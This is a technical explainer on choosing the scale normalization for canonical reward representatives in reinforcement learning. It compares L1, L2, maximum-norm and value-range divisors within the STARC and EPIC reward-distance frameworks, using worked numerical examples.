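# Choosing the scale normalization for canonical reward representatives

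## Why a reward still needs a scale after shaping is removed

In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible. Writing a good reward function by hand is hard for most real tasks, so researchers often fit one to data, such as an expert's demonstrations or a person's choices between two clips of behavior. They then want to measure how far the fitted reward function is from the intended one. Subtracting one from the other number by number is a poor measure, because many different-looking reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order. The usual remedy is to replace each reward function, before the comparison, with a standard representative of all those that give the same ranking. This mostly means removing additive changes, chiefly a kind called shaping. The representative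 is then still undetermined up to a positive scale factor, which researchers fix by dividing each reward function by some measure of its size. Several measures work, but they give different distances.

### Policies and their ordering

The setting is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions. It has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$, and a transition function $\tau$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. It also has a distribution $\mu_0$ over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a,s')$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward received $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The environment is everything except $R$.

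A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action. An agent that follows $\pi$ produces a random path $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$, and the policy's expected return is the average discounted total over such paths:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward that $R$ assigns to step $t$ of the path. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the same expectation for an agent that starts in state $s$. Sorting all policies by $J$, from worst to best with ties allowed, gives the ordering of policies that $R$ induces. A reward is trivial if every policy has the same $J$ under it.

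The whole ordering of outcomes matters, even though an agent that optimizes a reward ends up at the top of it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the fitted reward puts C above B. As long as the agent can reach A, it goes there and nobody notices the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent heads for C, the outcome the user likes least. Comparing the whole orderings would have caught this error, which is missed by checking only the best policy.

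### Three changes that preserve the ordering

Multiplying a reward by a positive number $k$ multiplies every policy's $J$ by $k$, so no two policies change places. (A negative number turns the ordering upside down.)

Potential shaping is less obvious. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced it as a way to give an agent extra rewards during training without changing which policies are best. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and set

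$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a path, the term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step cancels $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and the same happens at each later step, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, the average of $-\Phi$ over starting states, which no policy can influence. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 1 everywhere is the same as shaping with $\Phi = -10$ in every state, and it raises every policy's expected return by 10. For tasks that can end, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) requires the potential to be zero in terminal states.

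The same work introduced the remaining change, redistribution of reward over next states, called S'-redistribution. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, and the rewards for the two transitions are 2 and 4. Changing them to 0 and 6 leaves the action's expected reward at 3, so every policy's expected return stays the same. Transitions that never occur in the environment can have any reward.

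Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in a fixed environment where every state is reachable, two rewards induce the same ordering of policies if and only if they differ by potential shaping, redistribution over next states and multiplication by a positive number, in any combination. A policy's visit counts are the discounted expected number of times it makes each transition, and $J(\pi)$ is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards. Because $J$ is linear in the visit counts, two rewards can rank all policies alike only if $J_1 = a J_2 + b$ for some positive $a$ and some constant $b$. The factor $a$ is a rescaling of the reward, and shaping can supply the constant $b$. It remains to show that rewards giving every policy the same $J$ differ only by shaping and redistribution. After accounting for redistribution, the rewards that share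 a given $J$ form a space with one dimension fewer than there are states. Adding shaping terms that average to zero over starting states gives a space of the same dimension inside it, so the two spaces coincide.

The words "in a fixed environment" matter because whether a redistribution is harmless depends on the transition probabilities. Rewards of 0 and 6 average to 3 only if they are equally likely. Gleave and colleagues wanted a comparison that holds across all environments with the same states, actions and discount factor, so they count two rewards as equivalent only if they differ by nothing more than shaping and a positive factor. This fits an earlier result by Ng and colleagues, who showed that any other kind of change to the reward can alter the optimal policy in some environment.

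Equivalence in this sense applies to the policies one could write down, not to how a training algorithm finds them. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task in which the learner responds to each step's reward. Standing still can earn a small bonus or be penalized there, depending on which of two potentials is used, even though the potentials differ only by a constant. Scale can also affect behavior. Boltzmann rationality, a common model of imperfect agents, assumes that they choose each action with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where $Q$ is the best return available after that action and $\beta$ is a fixed number. If two actions differ by 1 in $Q$ and $\beta = 1$, the agent prefers the better one at odds of about 2.7 to 1. Multiplying the reward by 10 raises the odds to about 22,000 to 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability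 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards yield the same Boltzmann-rational policy only if they differ by shaping and redistribution alone. Discarding the scale therefore means choosing to keep the ordering of policies and ignore how sharply a noisy agent would act on it.

### Canonicalize, divide, measure

The theorem suggests a way to compare rewards, which *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) turns into a general definition. A STARC ("standardised reward comparison") metric has three parts.

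1. A canonicalization $c$ maps each reward to a canonical reward $c(R)$. It must be linear, it may change $R$ only by shaping and redistribution, and it must send two rewards to the same place exactly when they differ by those two changes.
2. A scale normalizer $n$ assigns a size to the canonical reward, and division by that size gives the standardized reward

$$s(R) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{c(R)}{n(c(R))} & \text{if } c(R) \neq 0,\\[2ex] 0 & \text{if } c(R) = 0. \end{cases}$$

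3. A distance step $m$ measures how far apart two standardized rewards are, so that the distance between the original rewards is $d(R_1,R_2) = m(s(R_1), s(R_2))$.

The distance step usually computes the length of the difference between the two standardized rewards. The definition also allows other metrics that stay within constant factors of such a length, such as the angle between the two rewards, with a convention for the zero reward.

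The earlier EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues has almost the same form. It removes shaping from both rewards, computes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between the results over some distribution of transitions, and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Skalse and colleagues show that this equals half the L2 distance between the canonical rewards after each is divided by its L2 norm (the square root of a sum of squares, here weighted by the distribution). EPIC falls outside the STARC family because its canonicalization does not remove redistribution. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats EPIC as the pioneering method and STARC as the general framework that developed from it.

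### A problem with one state and four actions

The smallest useful example has a single state. Every action leads back to it, so redistribution across next states changes nothing, and shaping only adds the same constant to every action's reward. A reward is a list of numbers, one per action, such as (7, 4, 2, −1). The expected return of a policy is the average of these numbers under its action probabilities, divided by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the first action gives an expected return of 70, and choosing uniformly at random gives 30.

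One canonicalization that Skalse and colleagues propose works by subtracting a value function. Fix any policy $\pi$, the same one for every reward, and set

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \bar{R}(s,a) + \gamma\,\bar{V}^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where the bars mark averages over the next state, weighted by its probability after action $a$ in state $s$. The averaging removes redistribution, and $V^\pi$ acts as a potential that cancels whatever shaping the reward contained. Take $\pi$ to be the uniformly random policy. In the one-state problem its value is the mean reward over $1-\gamma$, here $3/0.1 = 30$, and the formula becomes

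$$c(R)(a) = R(a) - V^\pi + \gamma V^\pi = R(a) - (1-\gamma)V^\pi = R(a) - \text{mean}(R).$$

The first action gets 7 − 30 + 27 = 4, and the whole list becomes (4, 1, −1, −4), which doesn't depend on the discount factor. A shaped version of the same reward, such as (17, 14, 12, 9), has mean 13 and also becomes (4, 1, −1, −4). EPIC's canonicalization gives the same result here if it weights the four actions equally.

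Economists have long used steps similar to this one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of normalizations that single out one reward by fixing its average under a chosen "anchor" policy. If the anchor picks actions uniformly at random, the rewards in each state sum to zero, as they do in (4, 1, −1, −4). If the anchor always takes the same action, that action's reward is zero, as in a classic model of when to replace a bus engine. Using the first action as the anchor in the example would give (0, −3, −5, −8).

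Both lists are legitimate canonical rewards, but their L2 norms are about 5.8 and 9.9. Subtracting the mean gives the smallest L2 norm of any choice in this problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in larger problems too, each weighted L2 norm has exactly one canonicalization that makes every canonical reward as small as possible. The divisor is therefore always applied to a reward that already depends on the choice of canonicalization.

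### What goes wrong without the division

Canonicalization cannot remove the scale because it is linear, meaning $c(kR) = k\,c(R)$. Multiplying a reward by 100 therefore multiplies its canonical reward by 100. For example, if (7, 4, 2, −1) maps to (4, 1, −1, −4), then (700, 400, 200, −100) maps to (400, 100, −100, −400). Rescaling leaves a canonical reward unchanged only if that reward is zero.

Suppose we skipped the division and measured the L2 distance between canonical forms directly. Let $R$ be the reward (7, 4, 2, −1). The canonical forms of $R$ and $100R$ are 99 × 5.83, or about 577, apart, though the two rewards order every pair of policies the same way. The canonical forms of $0.001R$ and $-0.001R$ are only about 0.012 apart, though these rewards order every pair of policies oppositely unless they rate the two equal, and an agent that optimized one would do as badly as possible by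 the other. The equivalent pair is therefore 49,500 times farther apart than the opposite pair. The multipliers 100 and 0.001 were arbitrary, and other choices can make this ratio as large as we like, so no cut-off for "close enough" can reliably separate equivalent rewards from opposite ones. Skalse and colleagues use this argument to reject raw L2 distance, and Skalse (2025), in *STARC*, repeats it in a plain-language account of the method.

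Dividing by the L2 norm fixes both cases. $R$ and $100R$ both become roughly (0.69, 0.17, −0.17, −0.69), so the distance between them is 0. The tiny pair becomes that list and its negative, at distance 2, the maximum for two lists with norm 1. Distances also gain a fixed scale, so they can be compared across problems. EPIC halves them, so opposite rewards score 1 and uncorrelated rewards, which are at right angles, score $\sqrt{2}/2$. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses this value, "about 0.7", as its reference point for unrelated rewards when it tracks how rewards change over successive rounds of redesign.

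The L2 norm is one candidate among many. The definition asks only that $n$ be a norm, which means that for all canonical rewards $v$ and $w$ and every number $k$:

- $n(v) \geq 0$;
- $n(v) = 0$ only if $v$ is zero everywhere;
- $n(kv) = |k|\,n(v)$;
- $n(v+w) \leq n(v) + n(w)$.

The rule about $|k|$ matters most because it makes positive scale factors cancel. For positive $k$, $s(kR) = k\,c(R)/(k\,n(c(R))) = s(R)$. The condition on zero ensures that the divisor is zero only for trivial rewards, whose canonical reward is zero and which $s$ maps to zero. The last inequality implies that the sizes of two canonical rewards differ by at most the size of their difference, so a small error in a reward cannot make the divisor jump.

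The function $n$ has to obey these rules only on canonical rewards, so it need not be a norm on all rewards. For example, it can be the gap between the best and worst achievable expected return. Canonicalization turns each class of equivalent non-trivial rewards into a ray from zero, and scale normalization maps each ray to its point of size 1. In the one-state example, the rays fill the three-dimensional space of lists of four numbers that sum to zero, and the points of size 1 form a closed surface around the origin. This surface is a sphere for the L2 norm. Other norms give surfaces with flat faces and corners, and the same two rays can then meet the surface at points that are closer together or farther apart. The choice of norm affects only the distances between rewards that order policies differently, because Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric assigns distance zero to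 exactly the pairs with the same ordering of policies.

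## Dividing by L1, L2 or the largest absolute value

The simplest scale normalizers measure the entries of the canonical reward directly, without asking what any policy could earn. Write $v$ for a canonical reward, treated as a list with one number $v_i$ for each of the $N$ transitions. The three usual choices are

$$L_1(v) = \sum_i |v_i|, \qquad L_2(v) = \sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}, \qquad L_\infty(v) = \max_i |v_i|.$$

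The L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, so one entry of 10 contributes as much as a hundred entries of 1. The maximum norm, $L_\infty$, is the largest absolute value. For the canonical reward (4, 1, −1, −4), these norms are 10, 5.83 and 4. The two entries of size 4 account for 80% of the L1 norm and 94% of the sum of squares, and they alone determine the maximum.

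For any list of $N$ entries, $L_\infty \le L_2 \le L_1$, where $L_\infty$ is the largest absolute value. All three are equal if only one entry is nonzero. If all entries have the same nonzero size, $L_1$ is $\sqrt{N}$ times $L_2$, and $L_2$ is $\sqrt{N}$ times $L_\infty$. These are the largest possible ratios. How much the norms differ therefore depends on how evenly the reward is spread over transitions.

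### Concentrated and flat rewards

In a one-state problem with 1,000 actions, any list of action rewards that sums to zero is a canonical reward. A concentrated reward gives 1 to one action, −1 to another and 0 to the rest. A flat reward gives 1 to half of the actions and −1 to the other half. Both have a largest absolute value of 1, but their L1 norms are 2 and 1,000, and their L2 norms are 1.41 and 31.6.

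Dividing by the L1 norm makes the absolute values of every reward add up to 1. This total is split between two actions in the concentrated reward, giving entries of 0.5 and −0.5, and among a thousand actions in the flat reward, giving entries of 0.001 or −0.001. Dividing by the largest absolute value instead makes that value 1 in every reward. This makes the concentrated reward smaller relative to the flat one, because its two entries are then no larger than the flat reward's thousand entries.

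The choice of divisor can have a large effect on L2 distances. In one example, two concentrated rewards are at right angles to each other, and so are two flat rewards. After division by L1, the concentrated pair is 1 apart and the flat pair only 0.045. After division by the largest absolute value, the distances are 2 and 44.7. Only division by L2 puts both pairs at the same distance, 1.41. Anyone who divided by L1 and treated distances below 0.1 as small would conclude that the two unrelated flat rewards were nearly the same.

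### How the divisor enters the distance

A short derivation shows where these differences come from. Let $x$ and $y$ be two standardized rewards, with L2 lengths $a$ and $b$, and let $k$ be the cosine of the angle between them. With L2 as the distance step,

$$d^2 = \sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2 = a^2 + b^2 - 2abk = (a-b)^2 + 2ab(1-k).$$

Dividing a reward by a positive number does not change its direction, so $k$ is the same for every normalizer. The normalizer affects the distance only through $a$ and $b$.

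Dividing by the L2 norm gives both rewards length 1, so the term $(a-b)^2$ vanishes and $d^2 = 2(1-k)$ depends only on the angle. With the L1 norm as the divisor, the length $a$ is the ratio of the reward's L2 norm to its L1 norm, which is larger for concentrated rewards. With the largest absolute value as the divisor, $a$ is the ratio of the L2 norm to that value, which is larger for flat rewards. With either of these two divisors, a difference in shape adds distance through $(a-b)^2$, even if the angle is small. The lengths also multiply the angle term, so the same angle adds more distance between two long rewards than between two short ones.

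This can change which of two candidates looks closer to the truth. Let the true canonical reward be $T = (4, 1, -1, -4)$, and suppose two methods of fitting a reward produced

- $F = (1, 1, -1, -1)$, which separates the two good actions from the two bad ones but misses the gap of 3 within each pair;
- $S = (3, -1, -1, -1)$, which identifies the best action but rates the other three equal, although $T$ spreads them over a gap of 5.

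The cosine between $T$ and $F$ is 0.857 and the cosine between $T$ and $S$ is 0.792, so $F$ is closer to $T$ in direction.

| Divisor | Sizes of T, F, S | L2 lengths after division | Distance T to F | Distance T to S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10, 4, 6 | 0.583, 0.500, 0.577 | 0.300 | 0.374 |
| L2 | 5.83, 2, 3.46 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.534 | 0.645 |
| Largest absolute value | 4, 1, 3 | 1.458, 2, 1.155 | 1.061 | 0.890 |

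Under L1, $T$ becomes (0.4, 0.1, −0.1, −0.4) and $F$ becomes (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25). They differ by 0.15 in every entry, which gives a distance of 0.3. Under the maximum norm, $T$ becomes (1, 0.25, −0.25, −1) and $F$ stays at (1, 1, −1, −1). They agree on the first and last actions and differ by 0.75 on the middle two, which gives a distance of 1.061.

$F$ is closer to $T$ after division by the L1 or L2 norm, but $S$ is closer after division by the maximum norm. In the decomposition, the squared distance after division by the maximum norm is 0.294 + 0.831 from $T$ to $F$ and 0.092 + 0.700 from $T$ to $S$, so both terms are larger for $F$. $F$ makes the smaller angle with $T$, but this division gives it length 2, the greatest possible for four entries. $S$ has the smallest length possible after this division for four numbers that sum to zero.

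The reversal also occurs when the divisor and the distance step use the same norm. In an appendix, Gleave and colleagues define a version of their distance that does this and halves the result. Every standardized reward then has length 1 in the norm that measures the distance, so by the triangle inequality the result lies between 0 and 1, whichever norm is used. Before halving, $F$ is closer under L1, at 0.600 against 0.667 for $S$, while $S$ is closer under the maximum norm, at 0.667 against 0.750 for $F$.

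### Offsets that remain in the divisor

L2 also fits better with canonicalization. Adding a constant to every entry of $S$ changes nothing that a policy can affect, but it changes the norm of the list. Adding 1 gives (4, 0, 0, 0) and lowers the L1 norm from 6 to 4. Subtracting 1 gives (2, −2, −2, −2) and lowers the largest absolute value from 3 to 2. So under L1 and the maximum norm, part of the divisor measures an offset that doesn't affect how policies are ordered.

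A better canonicalization cannot remove this problem, because canonicalization has to be linear. For a reward that gives 1 to one of the four actions and 0 to the others, subtracting 0 minimizes the L1 norm, while subtracting 1/2 minimizes the largest absolute value. The four rewards of this kind, one for each action, add up to the constant reward (1, 1, 1, 1), for which the best constant to subtract is 1 under either norm. A linear rule would have to subtract the sum of the four separate constants, which is 0 for L1 and 2 for the largest absolute value. For L2, the separate constants are 1/4 each, and they do add up to 1.

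This fits the earlier result about size-minimizing canonicalizations, which Skalse and colleagues prove only for weighted L2 norms. They also tested a reward transformation that removes shaping by searching for the smallest equivalent reward, but they left out the maximum norm because the search did not converge for it.

### Weighted norms

All the norms so far count every transition equally, including those that never happen. This is a poor choice for most environments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 transitions from one cell to another. An agent that moves one step at a time can make fewer than 400 of them, so an unweighted norm can depend mostly on the rewards for jumps that the agent cannot make.

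A weighted norm gives each transition a weight $w_i$:

$$L_{p,w}(v) = \Big(\sum_i w_i\,|v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

with $p = 1$ or $p = 2$. If the weights are probabilities, this is an average over transitions drawn at random. For $p = 1$ it is the mean absolute reward, and for $p = 2$ it is the root of the mean squared reward. Gleave and colleagues take the weights from a coverage distribution, a chosen distribution over transitions, such as those that a randomly acting agent produces. In their experiments, Skalse and colleagues weight each transition by $\tau(s,a,s')$, the probability of reaching $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, so impossible transitions get weight zero.

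The weights determine how much each transition contributes to the scale. Suppose the first action in the four-action example has weight 0.7 and the others have weight 0.1 each. The weighted L2 norm of $T$ is then $\sqrt{13}$, or 3.61, and the first action contributes 86% of the sum under the root, compared with 47% under equal weights. With these weights in both steps, the distance from $T$ is 0.338 for $F$ and 0.316 for $S$. The ranking reverses again, this time with L2 throughout, because most of the weight is now on the action that $S$ correctly singles out.

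How much this matters in practice depends on the rewards. Gleave and colleagues fitted rewards by four methods in a simulated maze and measured each one's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions: transitions from a random policy, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. No distance changed by as much as a factor of two, and the four fitted rewards kept the same order. A badly chosen distribution had a much larger effect. When they drew transitions only from a tiny square that excluded the goal, the distance of the best fitted reward rose from 0.036 to 0.705, and it no longer ranked first. (The distribution also enters EPIC's canonicalization, so the divisor accounts for only part of the change.)

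For the canonicalization that subtracts a value function, weighting the L1 or L2 norm by transition probabilities only changes each norm by a factor that is the same for every reward. This canonicalization averages over next states, so its output for a state and action doesn't depend on the next state. The weights for each state and action add up to 1, so the weighted sum counts each output once, while the unweighted sum counts it once per state.

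If we keep the weights inside the formula above and let $p$ grow, their effect disappears in the limit, leaving the plain maximum over all transitions with nonzero weight. For the weights to affect the maximum norm beyond this, we have to multiply each entry by its weight before picking the largest. Skalse and colleagues evidently did this, since their weighted and unweighted maximum norms give different results even with the value-function canonicalization.

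Using different weights in the divisor and the distance step is risky, especially with rewards fitted to data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that a fitted reward can take almost any value on a transition unlike those in its training data, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. Suppose such a transition has a spurious reward of 1,000, realistic transitions have rewards of about 1, and the canonicalization does not average the spurious value away.

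- If the divisor gives impossible transitions no weight but the distance step counts them, the value of 1,000 survives the division and dominates the distance.
- If the divisor counts them but the distance step does not, the 1,000 inflates the divisor and flattens every realistic entry to almost nothing.

If both steps use the same weights, the L2 lengths are again 1 and only the angle between the two lists matters, measured after multiplying each entry by $\sqrt{w_i}$.

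### Why EPIC's correlation is an L2 division

EPIC has no explicit division step because the Pearson correlation $\rho$ already includes the division. Gleave and colleagues and Skalse and colleagues both prove this.

1. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the values of the two canonical rewards on a transition drawn from the coverage distribution, with means $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ and standard deviations $\sigma_X$ and $\sigma_Y$. By definition,

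$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(X-\mu_X)(Y-\mu_Y)]}{\sigma_X\,\sigma_Y}.$$

2. If both means are zero, this simplifies to

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}[XY]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[X^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[Y^2]}}.$$

3. Each square root in the denominator is the L2 norm of a canonical reward, weighted by the probabilities of the transitions. If we multiply every entry of both lists by $\sqrt{w_i}$, the numerator becomes the ordinary dot product of the lists and the denominator the product of their lengths. The ratio is the cosine of the angle between them, so $\rho = k$.
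4. After division by the weighted L2 norm both lengths are 1, and the decomposition gives $d^2 = 2(1-\rho)$.
5. Halving the distance gives $d/2 = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is EPIC's formula.

With equal weights, the correlation between $T$ and $F$ is 0.857, so their EPIC distance is 0.267, half of the 0.534 in the table.

Step 2 needs canonical rewards with mean zero under the distribution that the correlation uses. EPIC's canonicalization is

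$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are independent draws from one distribution over states and $A$ is a draw from a distribution over actions. Now draw $s$, $a$ and $s'$ independently from these same distributions and take the average. The first and third terms cancel, and so do the second and fourth, because $s'$ has the same distribution as $S$. The mean is then zero. But this works only if the correlation uses the same independent draws as the canonicalization.

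In practice it usually doesn't. As Wulfe and colleagues note, EPIC canonicalizes with independently drawn states and actions but computes the correlation on transitions whose states and actions are sampled jointly. An agent's next state tends to be close to its current one, so real transitions are very different from independently drawn pairs of states, and the canonical reward can have a nonzero mean on them. Skalse and colleagues warn that some of the theory behind EPIC fails if the two distributions differ.

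The Pearson formula subtracts any remaining mean, so the Pearson distance is always half the weighted L2 distance between the rewards after subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting a constant is a form of shaping, so equivalent rewards still get the same representative. However, the divisor changes from the L2 norm to the standard deviation, which omits the $\mu_X^2$ term in $\mathbb{E}[X^2] = \sigma_X^2 + \mu_X^2$.

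This can matter, for example with the weights (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Under them $T$ has mean 2.4, and its size is 3.61 by the weighted L2 norm but 2.69 by the standard deviation. Half the L2 distance from $T$ is 0.169 for $F$ and 0.158 for $S$. The Pearson distances are 0.212 for $F$ and 0.214 for $S$, so the order narrowly changes back. Skalse and colleagues suggest making the two agree by subtracting the mean under the coverage distribution as the last step of canonicalization. The result is still a valid canonicalization, and its L2 norm equals the standard deviation.

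### Estimating the size from samples

Most environments have far too many transitions to add up, and continuous ones have infinitely many. L1 and L2 can still be estimated, because they are averages in disguise:

$$L_p(v) = N^{1/p}\,\big(\mathbb{E}_i\,|v_i|^p\big)^{1/p},$$

where $i$ is a transition drawn uniformly at random. Skalse and colleagues point out that the factor $N^{1/p}$ cancels if both steps use the same $p$. A random sample of transitions is then enough, and nobody needs to know $N$.

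If the normalization and the distance use different norms, the distance keeps a factor that depends on $N$. With L2 distance, dividing by L1 leaves a factor of $1/\sqrt{N}$, and dividing by the largest absolute value leaves $\sqrt{N}$. The factor is the same for every pair of rewards in one environment, so it does not affect rankings there. But distances from environments of different sizes are not comparable. In a continuous environment $N$ has no meaning, so one has to use averages from the start.

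To estimate EPIC, Gleave and colleagues sample one batch of transitions to compute the correlation and another batch of states and actions to canonicalize the reward of each transition. They omit the constant term $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')]$ because adding a constant doesn't change the Pearson correlation. Batches of 32,768 require about a billion evaluations of the reward. With batches of 4,096, they made 25 comparisons in a simple simulated task in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.023.

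Sampling is less accurate when the canonical rewards are noisy. Skalse and colleagues tested L2 division in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with a continuous state. They trained a neural network to approximate the value function that their canonicalization subtracts. The exact distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it is 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance from the true reward was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, where the exact distance is 2. The estimates put the rewards in the expected order, but the distances were far off.

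Noise that shrinks the cosine toward zero would explain the errors in both estimated distances. If the errors in the two canonical rewards are independent, they increase both $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$ but on average add nothing to $\mathbb{E}[XY]$, so both divisors are too large for the product. The estimated distance of 0.90 for the shaped copy corresponds to a cosine of 0.60 where the true one is 1, and the estimate of 1.71 for the negated reward corresponds to −0.46 where the true one is −1. Noise of this kind pulls every distance toward 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. Drawing more transitions would not help, because the errors come from the value function. Skalse and colleagues instead suggest that the estimates are too large because they sum absolute values, so noise can only increase them. This fits the shaped copy but not the negated reward, whose estimate is too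 small.

Samples can also miss the part of a reward that matters. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show this. It equals the true reward of their maze task everywhere except near one spot on the far side of a wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. Agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, against −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. A random policy rarely reaches the spot, and on its transitions the EPIC distance between the two rewards was only 0.017, smaller than for any of the four fitted rewards, two of which produced good agents. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from about 0.003 to 0.035, because the result depended on how many samples landed near the spot. The distance was 0.00005 on the expert's transitions and 0.397 on those from a mixture of both policies, which often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal.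 Gleave and colleagues conclude that a coverage distribution should be broad but limited to plausible transitions.

Rare peaks affect every norm, but they affect the maximum most. Suppose a canonical reward has absolute value 1 on all transitions except one in 10,000, where it is 10. A uniform sample of 4,096 transitions has a 66% chance of missing the peak, and a sample of 32,768 has a 4% chance. The true mean absolute value is 1.0009 and the true root mean square is 1.005, so a sample without the peak gives an L1 or L2 divisor that is wrong by half a percent or less. The maximum from that sample is 1 instead of 10. Two people who divided the same reward by its sampled maximum could therefore get standardized versions that differ by a factor of ten in every entry.

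If the reward values are exact, a sampled maximum can never exceed the true one, so its errors are all underestimates and do not cancel. With noisy values it can also be too high, because the largest of many values is often the one with the largest error. If each value carries an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest error among 32,768 samples is typically about 2. This is a particular problem for fitted rewards, whose worst errors are on unfamiliar transitions. For their continuous experiments, Skalse and colleagues took the largest value in the sample. They considered searching for the maximum with an optimization algorithm, but decided against it because they would have had to assume that the reward's absolute value is convex.

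## Dividing by the range of achievable returns

L1, L2 and the maximum norm depend only on a reward's entries. An entry counts the same whether the agent makes that transition at every step or almost never. The value range depends instead on what policies can earn:

$$n(R) = \max_\pi J(\pi) - \min_\pi J(\pi),$$

the best achievable expected return minus the worst. In the one-state problem with $\gamma = 0.9$, always taking the first action earns 40 under $T = (4, 1, -1, -4)$ and always taking the last earns −40, so the value range of $T$ is 80. Under the original reward (7, 4, 2, −1) the same two policies earn 70 and −10, which is again a range of 80. Shaping and redistribution never change the value range, so one can compute it from the raw reward, before any canonicalization.

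After the division, the best policy's return is 1 higher than the worst policy's. A difference of 0.1 between two policies' returns is then a tenth of the difference between the best and the worst, whatever the units of the original reward.

### Why the value range is a norm on canonical rewards

Skalse and colleagues prove that the value range satisfies the four conditions on a scale normalizer. Three of them hold for any rewards, canonical or not.

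- The range cannot be negative, since a maximum is never below a minimum.
- Multiplying $R$ by $k$ multiplies the range by $|k|$. If $k$ is negative, the best and worst policies swap roles.
- For the sum of two rewards, $J(\pi) = J_1(\pi) + J_2(\pi)$. No policy can earn more than $\max J_1 + \max J_2$ or less than $\min J_1 + \min J_2$, so the range of the sum is at most the sum of the ranges.

The remaining condition, that only the zero reward has size zero, fails for rewards in general. Every policy has a return of 10 under (1, 1, 1, 1), so this reward has a value range of 0 although none of its entries is 0. Any pure shaping term also has a value range of 0, as does a reward that gives 1 for one next state and −1 for another that is equally likely.

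Canonicalization removes these cases, because the only canonical reward with value range 0 is the zero reward. Suppose a canonical reward $v$ has value range 0. Every policy then has the same return under $v$, as it does under the zero reward, so the two rewards order policies identically. By the theorem on policy orderings, they differ only by shaping and redistribution (rescaling the zero reward changes nothing). A canonicalization maps such rewards to the same representative, so $c(v) = c(0) = 0$. Since $v$ is already canonical, $c(v) = v$, and therefore $v = 0$.

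The argument requires a canonicalization that removes redistribution as well as shaping. EPIC's canonicalization removes only shaping, so some of its nonzero outputs have value range 0, and dividing them by their range would be dividing by zero.

### What the value range measures

The difference from the L2 norm is large when some of the agent's choices rarely matter. For example, suppose an environment has two actions and two states, one common and one rare. The agent starts in the common state. At each step, whichever action it takes, the next state is rare with probability 0.001 and common otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected discounted number of visits is 9.991 for the common state and 0.009 for the rare one.

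Let $C$ be a reward that gives 1 for the first action and −1 for the second in the common state, and 0 for both in the rare state. Let $D$ give the same rewards with the two states swapped. Both are canonical if the canonicalization subtracts the value of the uniformly random policy, and both have an L2 norm of 2. Their value ranges are 19.98 and 0.018, a ratio of about 1,100. Weighting the L2 norm by transition probabilities would still give them equal norms, because those weights depend on where an action leads, not on how often the agent can take it.

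Geometrically, the lists of visit counts for all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Since $J(\pi)$ is the dot product of a policy's list with the reward, the value range of $v$ is its L2 norm times the width of the polytope in the direction of $v$. Dividing by the L2 norm does not account for this width, which in the example is large in the direction of $C$ and very small in the direction of $D$.

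### Worst-case regret

The value range also appears in the definition of the quantity that reward distances are supposed to predict. Regret is the return lost by following one policy instead of another. For two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, worst-case regret is

$$\max_{\pi_1,\pi_2:\; J_2(\pi_2)\,\ge\, J_2(\pi_1)} \frac{J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2)}{\text{value range of } R_1}.$$

Switching from policy $\pi_1$ to a policy $\pi_2$ that $R_2$ ranks at least as high may lower the value under $R_1$. The formula gives the largest possible drop as a fraction of the value range of $R_1$. This fraction is 0 if the rewards order policies identically and 1 if they order them oppositely. The policies need not be optimal under any reward, so the definition covers an agent that only partly optimizes $R_2$.

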